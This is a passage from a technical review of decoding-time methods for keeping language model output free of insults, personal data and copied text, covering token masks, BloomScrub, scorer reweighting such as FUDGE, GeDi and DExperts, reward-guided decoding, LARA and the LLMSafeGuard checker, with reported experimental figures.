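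The timing of the mask matters more for personal data than for insults. If the mask blocks only the tenth digit of a phone number, the first nine are already on the screen, and a reader can find the last one in at most ten guesses. The last digit of a payment card number takes no guessing, because it is a checksum that anyone can calculate from the others. The mask therefore has to act early in the number, when the digits could still turn out to be a price, a date or an order number.

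*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) presents detectors for email addresses, IP addresses and North American phone numbers, and shows how much detectors for finished text rely on what surrounds a match. One rule rejects a possible phone number if another digit follows it, because the whole number is then too long. Others check the nearby text for signs that the digits are a part number or an ISBN. A decoder can apply these rules only to text that already exists. When the model proposes the tenth digit, the decoder cannot yet check whether an eleventh will follow or whether the next words will be "is the ISBN".

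Other disclosures have no fixed format. "The man in the flat above the bakery has just come back from rehab" contains no number, address or name, yet it could identify a patient to everyone on the street. The same sentence would be harmless in a novel. A longer list of patterns wouldn't help, because whether the sentence is a violation depends on facts outside the text.

### Masks compared with instructions

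An operator could also tell the model which words to avoid. Candussio and colleagues compared this with masking in the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a target word without using the forbidden words on a card. They used 194 Italian cards and two open models, Gemma-3-4b and gpt-oss-20b, and ran the second model with and without written reasoning before its answer.

Their instruction prohibited the listed words and any word with the same root. Throughout the description, the stem mask blocked every token that could begin a forbidden stem or that started with one. They also tested the backtracking decoder described above and a form of activation steering that used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal state into more interpretable features, to push the model away from features linked to the forbidden words. Without any of these measures, between 24.7% and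 34.0% of descriptions complied with the rules. The table gives the percentage for each method.

| Method | Gemma-3-4b | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 91.2 | 72.2 | 97.4 |
| Stem mask | 98.5 | 82.5 | 92.3 |
| Backtracking | 96.4 | 82.0 | 87.1 |
| Activation steering | about 56 | Not tested | Not tested |

The masks did better than the instruction in two of the three columns but worse when gpt-oss-20b could reason first. Almost all the remaining failures under the masks were descriptions that used the target word. This breaks the rules of Taboo, but the masks allowed it because the target wasn't on the list of forbidden words.

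Candussio and colleagues also measured how useful the descriptions were by giving each one to a second model and checking whether the first token of the target was among its ten most likely guesses. With Gemma-3-4b both describing and guessing, the token was among them for 11.3% of descriptions written under the instruction, 17.0% of those from the backtracking decoder and 21.1% of those from steering. They suggest that an instructed model becomes overly cautious and vague, while a blocked one has to find a more precise paraphrase. The differences are only tentative evidence about quality, because all the scores are low and the guessing models were small and much worse at guessing than people.

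Rana investigated why an instruction not to use a word fails. He gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use that word. For each question, he first measured P₀, the probability that the model would give the word without the prohibition. He then drew 16 answers under the prohibition, or 40,000 in total. The chance of a violation rose with P₀ approximately as

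p(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀)

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The formula gives about 5% when the model had no inclination to use the word and about 45% when it was certain to. Individual questions varied widely around this curve.

Rana found that when an instruction to avoid a word failed, it was usually too weak. Among questions with P₀ of at least 0.8, the instruction lowered the word's probability by 0.19 on average in failures and by 0.90 in successes. Another common explanation is that naming a word makes the model more likely to say it. The instruction did raise the word's probability in 27% of failures, but also in 13% of successes. Successes and failures diverged only in the last six of the model's 28 layers. When Rana replaced the internal states in those layers with states recorded without the instruction, much of the instruction's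 effect disappeared. The same change in early layers had no effect.

These failure rates are much higher than Gemma's in Taboo, probably because the tasks differ. A Taboo player has up to 30 words to talk around the forbidden ones, whereas Rana's questions required a single word and prohibited the natural answer. His results also come from one fairly small model.

A mask acts after the last layer, so it blocks a word even when the instruction to avoid it has failed. But it can't supply a good alternative. In Rana's failures with high P₀, the forbidden word still had a probability of about 0.86 under the instruction. A mask would redistribute that probability among the alternatives, which shared only 0.14, making each about seven times as likely whether or not any of them answered the question.

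### Detecting and rewriting copied passages

A mask can't revise what the model has already written, so it leaves the beginning of each copied passage in place. BloomScrub, the system Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) present in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, avoids this by revising the model's complete drafts. It looks up every 25-character sequence of a draft in a Bloom filter of protected texts, ignoring differences in case, spacing and punctuation, and joins overlapping matches into longer quotations. If any quotation reaches a set length, a language model rewrites the draft using a list of the copied passages. The system repeats both steps until no long quotation remains or it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

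The rewriting model may fail to remove a long quotation, so the loop alone cannot guarantee that none reaches the user. An optional last step provides this guarantee by replacing any answer that still contains a quotation above the limit with a refusal. It works because a Bloom filter never misses an entry. If an operator switches off the refusals, the system still rewrites answers, but long quotations may get through.

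Zhang and colleagues gave a model the openings of news articles from two sets and measured the longest overlap between any answer and the real continuation. BloomScrub reduced this overlap from 542 characters to 54 on one set and from 314 to 50 on the other, while MemFree reduced it to 73 and 164. Scores on factual questions about the articles hardly changed.

Rewriting also interferes less with harmless matches. An institution's full name can be longer than the limit, and a strict mask would always prevent the model from completing it. The rewriting model can keep the name and change the sentence around it, although the refusal step may still reject the answer if the name alone exceeds the limit. BloomScrub doesn't need access to token probabilities, so it works with models that are available only through an online service. However, the user sees nothing until the checks are complete, and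 close paraphrases still pass unchanged.

### Transfer to new lists and spillover

These methods transfer easily because the operator only has to replace the list, with no labelled examples, training or change to the decoder. Variants have blocked program code, English prose, Czech translations and Italian game cards. The guarantee covers only what is on the list, so the protection depends on how well the list represents the actual concern. Ten-token sequences represent exact copying well, but a set of number formats covers only part of privacy.

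There is no general reason to expect a mask to protect against content that isn't listed. At any step where no candidate token would complete a listed match, the mask removes nothing, so the probabilities are exactly those of the unprotected model. Spillover can arise only in texts where the mask has already blocked something, for instance if blocking a slur diverts the model from a threat that would have followed it. Blocking may also divert the model towards unwanted output, as may have happened in Taboo when models with their usual words blocked used the target word.

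Training a model to avoid listed words can affect more of its text than masking them does. In *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023), Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck penalise a model during training for the probability it gives to small variations of its own text that contain a listed toxic word. Toxicity, as scored by Perspective API, fell greatly, while perplexity rose very little. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model and is a rough proxy for fluency. Some of the fall in toxicity is probably due to the absence of the listed words, which Perspective API is likely to score as toxic. But training changes the model's weights, so it can also alter sentences that contain no listed word. A mask changes such sentences only if it has intervened earlier in the text.

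## Reweighting tokens with a trained scorer

Decoders in this family use a scorer trained on labelled examples. This lets them enforce constraints that depend on meaning, such as a ban on insults or on sentences that would identify a patient, even though nobody can list every case. But every new rule needs new training data.

### The reweighting formula

Under true conditioning, the decoder multiplies each token's probability by Φ, the chance that the finished text will satisfy the constraint. A scorer provides an estimate of Φ, written s, and most decoders raise it to a strength α:

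p′(y | prefix) = p(y | prefix) · s(prefix + y)^α / Z

Here y is a candidate token, and Z is the sum of the numerators over all candidates, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If α is 0, the scorer has no effect. If α is 1 and the scorer is perfect, the result is true conditioning. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) derives the formula from Bayes' rule and keeps α at 1, because any other value departs from the derivation. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) uses an α above 1 to push harder towards the desired text.

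Suppose the model gives an insult a probability of 0.6 and a neutral word 0.4, and a politeness scorer gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With α at 1, multiplying each probability by its score gives 0.06 and 0.36. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.42, gives new probabilities of 0.14 and 0.86. The table repeats the calculation for three choices between a copied phrase and an original one, using the same politeness scorer.

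| Choice | Model alone | Politeness scores | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult or neutral word | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.14, 0.86 |
| Copied or original phrase, equally polite | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| Copied abusive lyric or polite original | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.95 | 0.44, 0.56 |
| Copied hymn or blunt original | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.95, 0.70 | 0.67, 0.33 |

The politeness scorer doesn't change the probabilities of equally polite phrases. It makes the copied lyric less likely only because the lyric is the ruder phrase. Spillover protection depends on this overlap between copying and rudeness. In the hymn example, the copied phrase is the more polite one, so the scorer makes copying more likely.

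A higher strength can't create overlap, and it eventually damages the text. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) reports a test of eight strengths on 200 prompts, measuring how far the output's toxicity was from the level each user accepts. This error fell by 33.6% at a strength of 10,000, with a perplexity of 2.6. At 30,000 it fell by only 30.9%, and perplexity rose to 11.7. These strengths can't be compared directly with the 1 in the example, because the effect of a given strength depends on the units of the scores.

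### FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts

Three methods from 2020 and 2021, all developed on GPT-2 models, established the main ways to obtain s.

Yang and Klein's method, FUDGE, uses a classifier that reads a prefix and predicts whether the finished text will satisfy the constraint. To train it, they cut each labelled text at many points and give every prefix the label of the whole, so the classifier can favour words that lead towards the goal. When the topic was space, the decoder wrote "a mysterious ship" because the phrase leads easily to "Earth", which was on the topic's word list, although "ship" was not. For the poetry and topic tests, Yang and Klein trained on text from 10 million passages generated by GPT-2, which a program could label by checking rhymes or looking for words. For formality in translation, they needed a dataset labelled by people. Since the classifier has to evaluate each candidate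 separately, FUDGE considers only the 200 most probable tokens.

GeDi gets scores for the whole vocabulary at once from a second language model, which has learned to write two kinds of text, such as toxic and non-toxic, according to a label placed at the start. The software runs this model once with each label. If the two kinds are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

s = P(text | wanted label) / (P(text | wanted label) + P(text | unwanted label))

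Suppose the labels are "positive" and "negative", the training texts are film reviews, and the prefix is equally likely under both labels. The word "cinematic" might have a probability of 0.08 under each label, which gives a score of 0.5. "Dreadful" might have a probability of 0.001 under "positive" and 0.009 under "negative", which gives a score of 0.1. The comparison cancels out the vocabulary that all film reviews share, so the scores reflect sentiment. In Krause and colleagues' test on the openings of book chapters, raters judged that 55% to 61% of the positive continuations written directly by the film-review models resembled film reviews, compared with 2% when the same models only guided GPT-2.

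Krause and colleagues also found that a scorer could handle new topics to a limited extent without refitting. They trained it on four news topics and then gave it the names of others, including "space", "history" and "cars". It steered GPT-2 towards these topics after short, neutral prompts, but less well after longer prompts. They tried only topics whose name is a single token, and the scorer probably relied on what its language model had already learned about those words. Naming a topic to write about is also much easier than defining a prohibition, since the word "defamation" doesn't specify which accusations are false.

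Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use two small language models, an expert fine-tuned on acceptable text and an anti-expert fine-tuned on unwanted text. Their decoder replaces s with the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to the next token:

p′(y | prefix) ∝ p(y | prefix) · (P_expert(y | prefix) / P_anti-expert(y | prefix))^α

This ratio can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability. If the two models describe their kinds of text exactly, the ratio equals, by Bayes' rule, the odds of compliance after the token divided by the odds before it. The odds before are the same for every candidate and cancel, so DExperts in effect weights tokens by odds, while GeDi uses probabilities. The difference matters when every candidate is very likely to comply. Raising the probability of compliance from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the odds about ten times higher, so DExperts can still alter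 harmless text considerably.

Liu and colleagues trained on about 160,000 toxic comments and 1.4 million non-toxic ones. Toxicity also fell substantially when they trained on only about 650 comments, which took three minutes on one GPU. The method can also work without examples of acceptable text if the base model is used in place of the expert, though the output was then less fluent and less varied. This is useful when an operator adds a new prohibition and has examples of past violations but no matching set of good answers.

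### Reward-guided decoding

More recent decoders often take their scores from a reward model, which represents human preferences in reinforcement learning from human feedback. It is trained on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. Training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the reward and σ the logistic function.

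Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give the general rule for using such a model at each token:

p′(y | prefix) ∝ p(y | prefix) · exp(w · r(prefix + y))

This is the reweighting formula with exp(r) in place of s and the weight w in place of α. A constant added to all the rewards cancels, so it doesn't matter here that rewards have no fixed zero.

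A reward model can represent a broad preference for harmless answers, so it may cover several rules at once. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) extends this approach with a process reward model, which scores the steps of an unfinished answer. A single general model of this kind improved several objectives and transferred across domains without retraining for each one. The objectives were qualities to increase, including helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, so the result provides little evidence about whether one scorer could enforce unrelated bans.

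Most of these decoders only rank what the base model proposes. If the prefix has already made an insult almost inevitable and every candidate scores 0.05, the scores leave the candidates' relative probabilities unchanged and the model still produces the insult. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) identifies dependence on the base model's candidates as a basic limitation of sampling methods. Its decoder inserts tokens at a few positions, using the reward model's gradients (the directions in which small changes would raise the reward) to choose them.

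### Scoring unfinished text

A reward model normally learns from finished answers, but a decoder needs a score after every token. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) warns that a model trained only on full texts may score partial ones inaccurately. It instead trains the model to score each prefix of the preferred answer above the corresponding prefix of the rejected one, a remedy similar to FUDGE's.

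An inherited label can be wrong for a single example. In the comment "I read your article on bees, you moron", the first four words are harmless but inherit the label "toxic". With enough data, the same opening also appears in polite comments, so the scorer learns how often such openings lead to toxic comments, which is the estimate the decoder needs. With too few labels, it may learn to penalise any mention of an article. Even with unlimited data, it learns how the writers of the training texts continued, and the language model may continue differently.

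*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes scoring a prefix by its best possible completion. This suits a decoder that will find that completion, but it scores prefixes too highly when the constraint is a ban and the decoder samples. In the earlier example, A and B would both receive the maximum score because a permitted token can follow either one, so the decoder would make the same mistake as with a step-by-step mask.

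Another option is to wait for more text before scoring, as *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) does by scoring blocks of tokens. On 50 random prompts, the correlation between the reward for an unfinished answer and the reward for the finished one increased steadily with each block. Scores are therefore least reliable at the beginning, when the decoder can still change most of the answer.

Chittepu and colleagues compared three of these approaches. ARGS applies a reward model for full answers to prefixes, PARGS trains on inherited labels, and CD-Q trains a scorer to predict the expected future reward. CD-Q did best, which they attribute to its more suitable training target. But with Llama-3.2-3B, all three methods produced answers that specialised reward and cost models scored as more harmless and less helpful than the unguided model's.

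A mismatch in subject or style can also weaken a scorer. Yang and Klein trained a formality scorer on writing about entertainment and music, then used it to guide English translations of informal Spanish conversations. With a translation model already fine-tuned on such conversations, the scorer raised the average formality score from 0.41 to 0.48 without reducing translation quality. The low guidance strength may partly explain the small gain. A separate model that rewrote the finished translations in a formal style scored 0.97 but more than halved translation quality. Yang and Klein conclude that this model had overfitted to its training data, which was also about entertainment and music.

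### Training data from a written description

Ashok and Póczos offer a procedure for constraints that have no labelled dataset. It needs a set of prompts from the intended task, a description of the constraint in ordinary language and a language model that can follow it:

1. The model that the operator wants to control answers every prompt.
2. A capable language model, which may be the same one, reads the description and optionally a few worked examples, then labels each answer.
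3. The operator trains a scorer on the labelled answers.

Suggested constraints include "understandable by a 5-year-old" and "in the style of a British rapper". The procedure reduces the mismatch between training and use because the training text comes from the controlled model and the intended prompts.

Its weakness is the second step. Ashok and Póczos state that the procedure works provided the labelling model can classify the examples reasonably well. The scorer learns any systematic error in the labels. If the labelling model labels every phone number as private, the scorer will suppress the pizzeria's number, and adding more text will not correct this.

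When violations are rare, most of the examples labelled as violations can be false alarms. Suppose a model leaks personal data in one answer out of 1,000, and an operator generates 10,000 answers, about ten of which contain a leak. If the labelling model finds all ten but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless answers, it produces about 100 false alarms, so fewer than one in ten of the "leaks" in the training data are real. The operator could use prompts designed to provoke leaks, but the training text would then be less typical of ordinary use. A person could also check the roughly 110 flagged answers, which takes far less work than labelling all 10,000.

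### Several constraints at once

An operator who wants to prevent insults, leaks and copying can multiply the scores for all three. With K constraints, the formula becomes

p′(y | prefix) ∝ p(y | prefix) · s₁^α₁ · s₂^α₂ · … · s_K^α_K

An operator who combines several scorers can train each one separately and add or remove one without changing the others. Yang and Klein combined scorers for metre, rhyme and the end of a sentence to complete couplets. Krause and colleagues suggested multiplying scorers for different kinds of unwanted text, and Liu and colleagues noted that their formula could include several experts and anti-experts, but neither group tested the idea.

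The product follows from Bayes' rule only if the constraints are independent given the text so far. If two scorers respond to the same feature, the decoder counts it twice. In the insult example, adding a second scorer that also gives 0.1 and 0.9 lowers the insult's probability from 0.14 to 0.02, as doubling the strength would. The same happens to an anatomical term that both scorers misclassify as an obscenity.

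Constraints can also conflict. For example, a rule against unsupported claims could favour quoting a source, while a rule against copying favours a paraphrase. If one scorer gives two candidates 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the products are equal, and the model chooses between the candidates as if neither scorer were there. The formula doesn't determine which rule matters more, so the operator has to decide by setting the strengths.

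Those strengths are hard to interpret if the scorers use different scales. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) reports that when decoders combine independently trained reward models, the model whose scores vary most dominates, regardless of its weight. If harmlessness rewards range from −10 to 10 and privacy rewards from −0.5 to 0.5, harmlessness can change the total four times as much as privacy, even when the operator gives privacy five times the weight. The operator therefore has to calibrate the scorers against each other, and recalibrate after replacing one.

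False alarms also accumulate across scorers. Suppose an operator blocks an answer if it fails any of ten scorers, and each scorer wrongly fails 2% of harmless answers. If their errors are independent, a harmless answer has a 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, chance of passing all ten, so the scorers together block about 18% of harmless answers. To keep the total at 2%, each scorer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%. The total would also stay at 2% if all ten wrongly failed the same answers, but the errors of scorers for unrelated rules are unlikely to overlap that much.

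### Calculating the weight for safety

Chittepu and colleagues' method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), replaces one manual weight with a calculated one. It uses a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harm. The operator sets a budget, which is the highest average cost allowed, and the decoder scores answers by

r − λ · c

where λ is the price of harm. For instance, suppose one answer has a reward of 2.0 and a cost of 1.0, and another has a reward of 1.5 and no cost. The first scores higher if λ is below 0.5, and the second if it is above.

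To find λ, the software samples several answers from the unguided model for each of a small set of prompts, then uses them to estimate the average cost for any λ. This cost can't increase as λ increases, so a binary search quickly finds the smallest λ that meets the budget. The theory applies to whole answers, as in Best-of-N sampling, which generates N complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Chittepu and colleagues call the calculated λ a heuristic for token-by-token decoding, because calculating exact next-token probabilities is infeasible.

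They tested Best-of-N with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B on prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. For the Llama model, the resulting λ was 0.6. Smaller values exceeded the budget, and larger ones reduced helpfulness more than necessary. When specialised reward and cost models graded the responses, LARA balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best among the decoding-time methods, though a retrained model did better.

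With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the Best-of-N results hardly changed between λ = 0 and the highest value tested. Chittepu and colleagues think GPT merges helpfulness and harmlessness into one quality, since its ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised graders. That is plausible, but it means the evidence for calibration depends on one type of grader.

The budget also limits only the average cost, so many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones. That may be acceptable for mild rudeness but not for leaked addresses. Chittepu and colleagues warn that the calculated λ may be wrong if real prompts differ from the calibration prompts. They suggest recalculating it on many random resamples of the calibration prompts and using one of the higher results, but they haven't analysed how well this works.

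### Toxicity categories weighted for each user

In *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Coroi (2026) tests a combination of six related scores. For each of the 20 most probable tokens, the classifier Detoxify rates general toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats. The decoder multiplies each score by a user-specific weight and subtracts the total from the token's log-probability. The weights come from PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated language models' answers.

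Coroi used Perspective API as a separate grader to measure the difference in toxicity between each new answer and an answer the same user had accepted. Three versions of the method reduced this difference by 15% to 21% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The absolute change was small, from about 0.011 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the best version, because most answers contained almost no toxicity to begin with. Accuracy on general knowledge questions fell by at most 0.7 percentage points. Generation slowed from about 31 tokens per second to between 13 and 15.

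Coroi tested whether the weights steered the output in the right direction by comparing them with the reductions in each category, using a measure that is 1 when the two are exactly proportional. The median was 0.845 with users' own weights and 0.765 with the weights of other users chosen at random. Most of the match therefore came from a pattern common to all users, and personalisation added a smaller but statistically significant amount. The six categories overlap heavily, so penalising one should tend to reduce the others, but the experiment doesn't measure this effect because the decoder penalised all six. A direct test would set the weight for threats to zero and check whether threats still declined.

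The thesis also gives an example in which reweighting changed what an answer said. Asked whether Islam is a peaceful religion, the unguided model emphasised conquests and terrorism, while the guided one emphasised compassion and tolerance. The score for identity attacks fell from 0.28 to 0.06. Toxicity classifiers can give high scores to harmless text about identity groups, so the lower score doesn't establish that the guided answer was better.

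In a fourth version, Coroi tried to learn the right strength for each combination of user and prompt. Coroi generated answers to 991 such combinations at every candidate strength, recorded which strength worked best and trained a classifier to predict it. The classifier was right every time on its training data but only 51% to 63% of the time on users it hadn't seen. Answers guided by the classifier were further from users' preferences than unguided answers. Coroi blames the data rather than the method, since PRISM's participants mainly judged helpfulness. The typical difference in toxicity between the answers they accepted and those they rejected was about 0.01, roughly the size of the random variation between a model's answers.

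## Rejecting candidates with a checker

A checker accepts or rejects whole candidates, rather than changing the odds of each token as a scorer does. If the checker rejects nothing, the output is unchanged. The checker can be a trained classifier, a short program or a comparison with stored examples, so an operator may be able to add a constraint without training anything.

### Comparing candidates with examples of violations

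LLMSafeGuard, the system that Dong and colleagues built, needs only a collection of texts that break the rule. A sentence-embedding model converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The checker measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. It works inside a beam search with K beams:

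1. The language model proposes the 2K most probable candidates.
2. The checker compares each candidate with every example and rejects it if any similarity reaches 0.3.
3. The model replaces the rejected candidates with the next most probable ones, until 2K have passed.
4. If every candidate in a round fails, the decoder rolls back to the point of the previous check and continues from there.

When a prefix has no good continuation, rollback removes the last few tokens so the model can try different wording. After "he called her a stupid", for example, almost every likely next word completes an insult, and rejecting them one by one only produces stranger words. Dong and colleagues rarely needed rollback, using it an average of 0.16 times per text in their toxicity test and twice per text in their copying test.

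Checking every token is slow, so the decoder adapts the interval between checks to the danger. The next check comes after

⌈2^(g · (0.3 − s))⌉ tokens

where s is the similarity between the current candidates and the examples, g is a setting with a default of 200, and the brackets mean rounding up. At a similarity of 0.29 the decoder waits 4 tokens, at 0.28 it waits 16, and at 0.27 it waits 64, which is longer than the whole text in the toxicity test. The published formula defines s as a minimum over similarities. Taken over all pairs of candidates and examples, that minimum would let one unrelated example postpone the next check almost indefinitely, so the software presumably uses each candidate's closest example.

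The adaptive interval cut generation time by 29% in the toxicity test and 24% in the copying test compared with checking every token, with slightly weaker protection in both. Dong and colleagues designed it this way because they saw the checker reject 42% of candidates at the first token of a toxicity test but only 5% after 25 tokens. They report this pattern only for toxicity, and a model can start copying at any point in a text.

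### The toxicity and copying tests

Dong and colleagues tested the same algorithm on two constraints, with different examples for each. For toxicity, they used 284 prompts chosen to provoke toxic continuations and scored the results with Perspective API. For copying, they gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of 100 paragraphs from popular books, named the book and asked for a continuation. They then measured the longest common subsequence of tokens between the output and the original. The figures appear to count only unbroken runs of tokens. A subsequence can strictly skip tokens, but two unrelated pages would then share far more than the four tokens reported below.

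| | Toxicity test | Copying test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-2-medium | LLaMA-13b |
| Beams and maximum length | 20 beams, 50 tokens | 2 beams, 200 tokens |
| Examples of violations | Toxic comments | Paragraphs from the books |
| Result without a safeguard | 0.788 | 11.09 tokens |
| Result with an instruction only | 0.785 | 10.08 tokens |
| Result with LLMSafeGuard | 0.124 | 4.03 tokens |
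| Perplexity, before and after | 5.60, 7.85 | 2.31, 3.95 |
| Seconds per text, before and after | 0.12, 0.51 | 17.6, 26.3 |

The abstract reports a 56.2% fall in overlap, but the figures in the results table give a fall of 63.7%. The abstract also reports a 29.7% improvement in toxicity, but that is relative to the best rival method, so it isn't comparable with either overlap figure. Relative to the unprotected model, toxicity fell by 84%.

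The toxicity and copying tests also compared LLMSafeGuard with different methods. In the toxicity test, GeDi scored 0.393 and CriticControl, a scorer trained by reinforcement learning, scored 0.428, both with much higher perplexity than LLMSafeGuard. The best rival was ContrastivePrefix, which trains a small set of vectors placed before the prompt. It scored 0.176, a figure Dong and colleagues took from the ContrastivePrefix paper. In the copying test, the only rivals were the bare model and an instruction not to plagiarise. MemFree had masked copied sequences during decoding in 2022, although Dong and colleagues believed that nobody had tackled copyright at that stage before. A comparison with MemFree would have shown whether similarity adds anything to exact matching.

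In one of their examples, the unprotected model reproduced 48 consecutive tokens of Professor McGonagall's speech about the Sorting ceremony in the first Harry Potter novel. With the checker, the longest match was 6 tokens. The new text still explains that the pupils will be sorted into houses and names all four, so the checker replaced the wording and kept the content. (Later work measures copying in more ways.)

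Both results are good evidence of method transfer, since replacing the examples was enough to enforce a different rule. Neither tests spillover protection, because Dong and colleagues didn't run the toxic examples against copied passages. They also didn't count how many harmless candidates the checker rejected in either test.

### The same settings on the two constraints

Dong and colleagues also varied the checker's settings, with very different effects on the two constraints. The table compares each change with the default, which uses all the examples, a threshold of 0.3 and g = 200. "Gain lost" is the share of the default's improvement over the unprotected model that the change removes.

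| Change | Toxicity | Gain lost | Overlap in tokens | Gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the examples | 0.149 | 4% | 6.67 | 37% |
| A tenth of the examples | 0.271 | 22% | 7.15 | 44% |
| Threshold of 0.4 | 0.282 | 24% | 4.18 | 2% |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 0.526 | 61% | 5.98 | 28% |
| Longer intervals (g = 500) | 0.169 | 7% | 7.32 | 47% |

Removing examples from the collection barely affects toxicity but severely weakens protection against copying. Dong and colleagues suggest that many toxic comments resemble one another, so the remaining ones substitute for those removed, while books contain so little repetition that nothing left in the collection closely matches a removed paragraph.

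The threshold has the opposite effect. The test passages came from the same books as the stored paragraphs, so the checker held the exact text it had to protect. A copy is very similar to its source, so it probably fails even a lenient check. The toxic comments came from separate training data, so the checker had to detect new insults by their resemblance to old ones. That resemblance is often loose, so a threshold of 0.4 lets many new insults through.

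Checking less often weakens protection against copying more than protection against toxicity, probably because the model can resume a memorised passage between checks. Most rejections in the toxicity test came near the beginning of the output, where the decoder checks regardless of the interval.

These explanations are plausible but unproven. The two tests differ not only in constraint but also in base model, number of beams and length of text, any of which could account for part of the contrast. Running both constraints on one model would separate them. Some of the smaller differences may also be noise. For example, toxicity was slightly lower at a threshold of 0.6 than at 0.5, although 0.6 is the looser check and should let more toxic text through.

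A default of 0.3 worked for both constraints, but at 0.2 the checker rejected nearly every candidate and the decoder searched without end. Dong and colleagues chose the default by comparing results in the same experimental setting as their main tests, so the main results may be inflated. They warn that their findings "might not be generalized to other tasks".

### Looking ahead

A checker that reads only the prefix can't reject a candidate because of the text likely to follow it. Tu, Yavuz and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Anticipatory Text Generation*, give the example of a sentence about driving that has to include the word "snow". The model assigns a higher probability to "summer" than to "winter" as the continuation. "Summer" breaks no rule, but "winter" makes it much easier to mention snow later.

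NeuroLogic A*esque, a 2022 successor to NeuroLogic Decoding, handles such cases for word constraints by looking ahead a fixed number of tokens. Its name refers to A-star, a search algorithm that ranks partial routes by the distance covered plus an estimate of the distance remaining. DeAL later extended the lookahead approach to other rules.

Lookahead estimates Φ, the chance that the finished text will satisfy the constraint, but a single continuation can be misleading. Suppose the next token after a candidate is an insult with probability 0.4 and a harmless word with probability 0.6. Greedy lookahead always chooses the harmless word, so the candidate passes, although Φ is at most 0.6. If the insult had a probability of 0.6, the same candidate would fail every time. Sampling many continuations and counting the violations would give a better estimate but take much more computation.

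The length of the lookahead also limits which constraints a decoder can check. A 32-token lookahead is enough to check whether a summary will end within ten words, but not whether a story will end up retelling someone else's plot. Because the decoder generates a lookahead for each candidate at each step, ten candidates require up to 320 provisional tokens for every token it keeps.

### Scoring a description of the constraint

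Tu and colleagues avoid writing provisional text. They describe the constraint in a sentence and measure how probable a language model finds that sentence when it follows the prefix:

R = log p(description | prefix) / (number of tokens in the description)

The decoder takes the 2k most probable candidates at each step and keeps the k with the highest value of log p(text so far) + λ · R. The reasoning is Bayes' rule again: a prefix that makes the description more probable is more likely to belong to a text that fits it. For the keywords "run", "team", "field" and "drill", the description announces a sentence with these concepts. For toxicity, they described the violation, "This will be a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment", so the better token is the one that makes the description less probable. An operator can therefore state a new constraint in one sentence. (Some other checkers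 read an entire written policy.)

However, a language model may be poor at judging whether text fits such descriptions. Tu and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences, only one of which contained all the required keywords, and most models gave the correct one the higher score. Accuracy fell sharply when the sentences were cut into prefixes that differed only in the last word, although many open models still exceeded 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. For toxicity, most models did better than chance on pairs of continuations, and several exceeded 60%.

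Even such a weak signal improved the output. Average coverage of the required keywords rose from 89.4% under ordinary beam search to 97.6% with Falcon-40B-Instruct, but only from 93.8% to 95.2% with LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. In these tests the decoder always added the keywords' own tokens to the candidates, which also helped.

In the toxicity test of 1,000 prompts, the decoder reweighted the 50 most probable tokens before sampling, so it scored candidates rather than strictly checking them. The probability of a toxic output fell from 0.215 to 0.125 with Falcon-7B-Instruct and from 0.140 to 0.108 with Alpaca-7B-Instruct. With Alpaca, the measure of distinct three-word sequences also fell by 23%, from 0.745 to 0.574, although Tu and colleagues call the loss of diversity minor.

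Dong and colleagues proposed comparing candidates with retrieved facts to prevent false statements, but did not test the idea. Tu and colleagues had already tried something similar. They gave models questions with three retrieved documents, used the documents in place of a description, and counted how many expected facts appeared in each answer. The table gives the percentages for questions whose documents supported the answer. Answers to ASQA questions should contain short facts, while answers to ELI5 questions should be long explanations containing three given claims.

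| Model | ASQA, beam search | ASQA, Tu and colleagues | ELI5, beam search | ELI5, Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 23.7 | 24.4 | 30.4 | 32.7 |
| Vicuna-13B | 11.9 | 14.5 | 22.2 | 26.3 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 23.1 | 24.6 | 49.2 | 50.3 |

The gains are consistent but small. A human evaluation of 30 ELI5 questions also found a small gain in correctness, 70.0% against 67.0% for beam search. When Tu and colleagues included questions with poor documents, every model did much worse.

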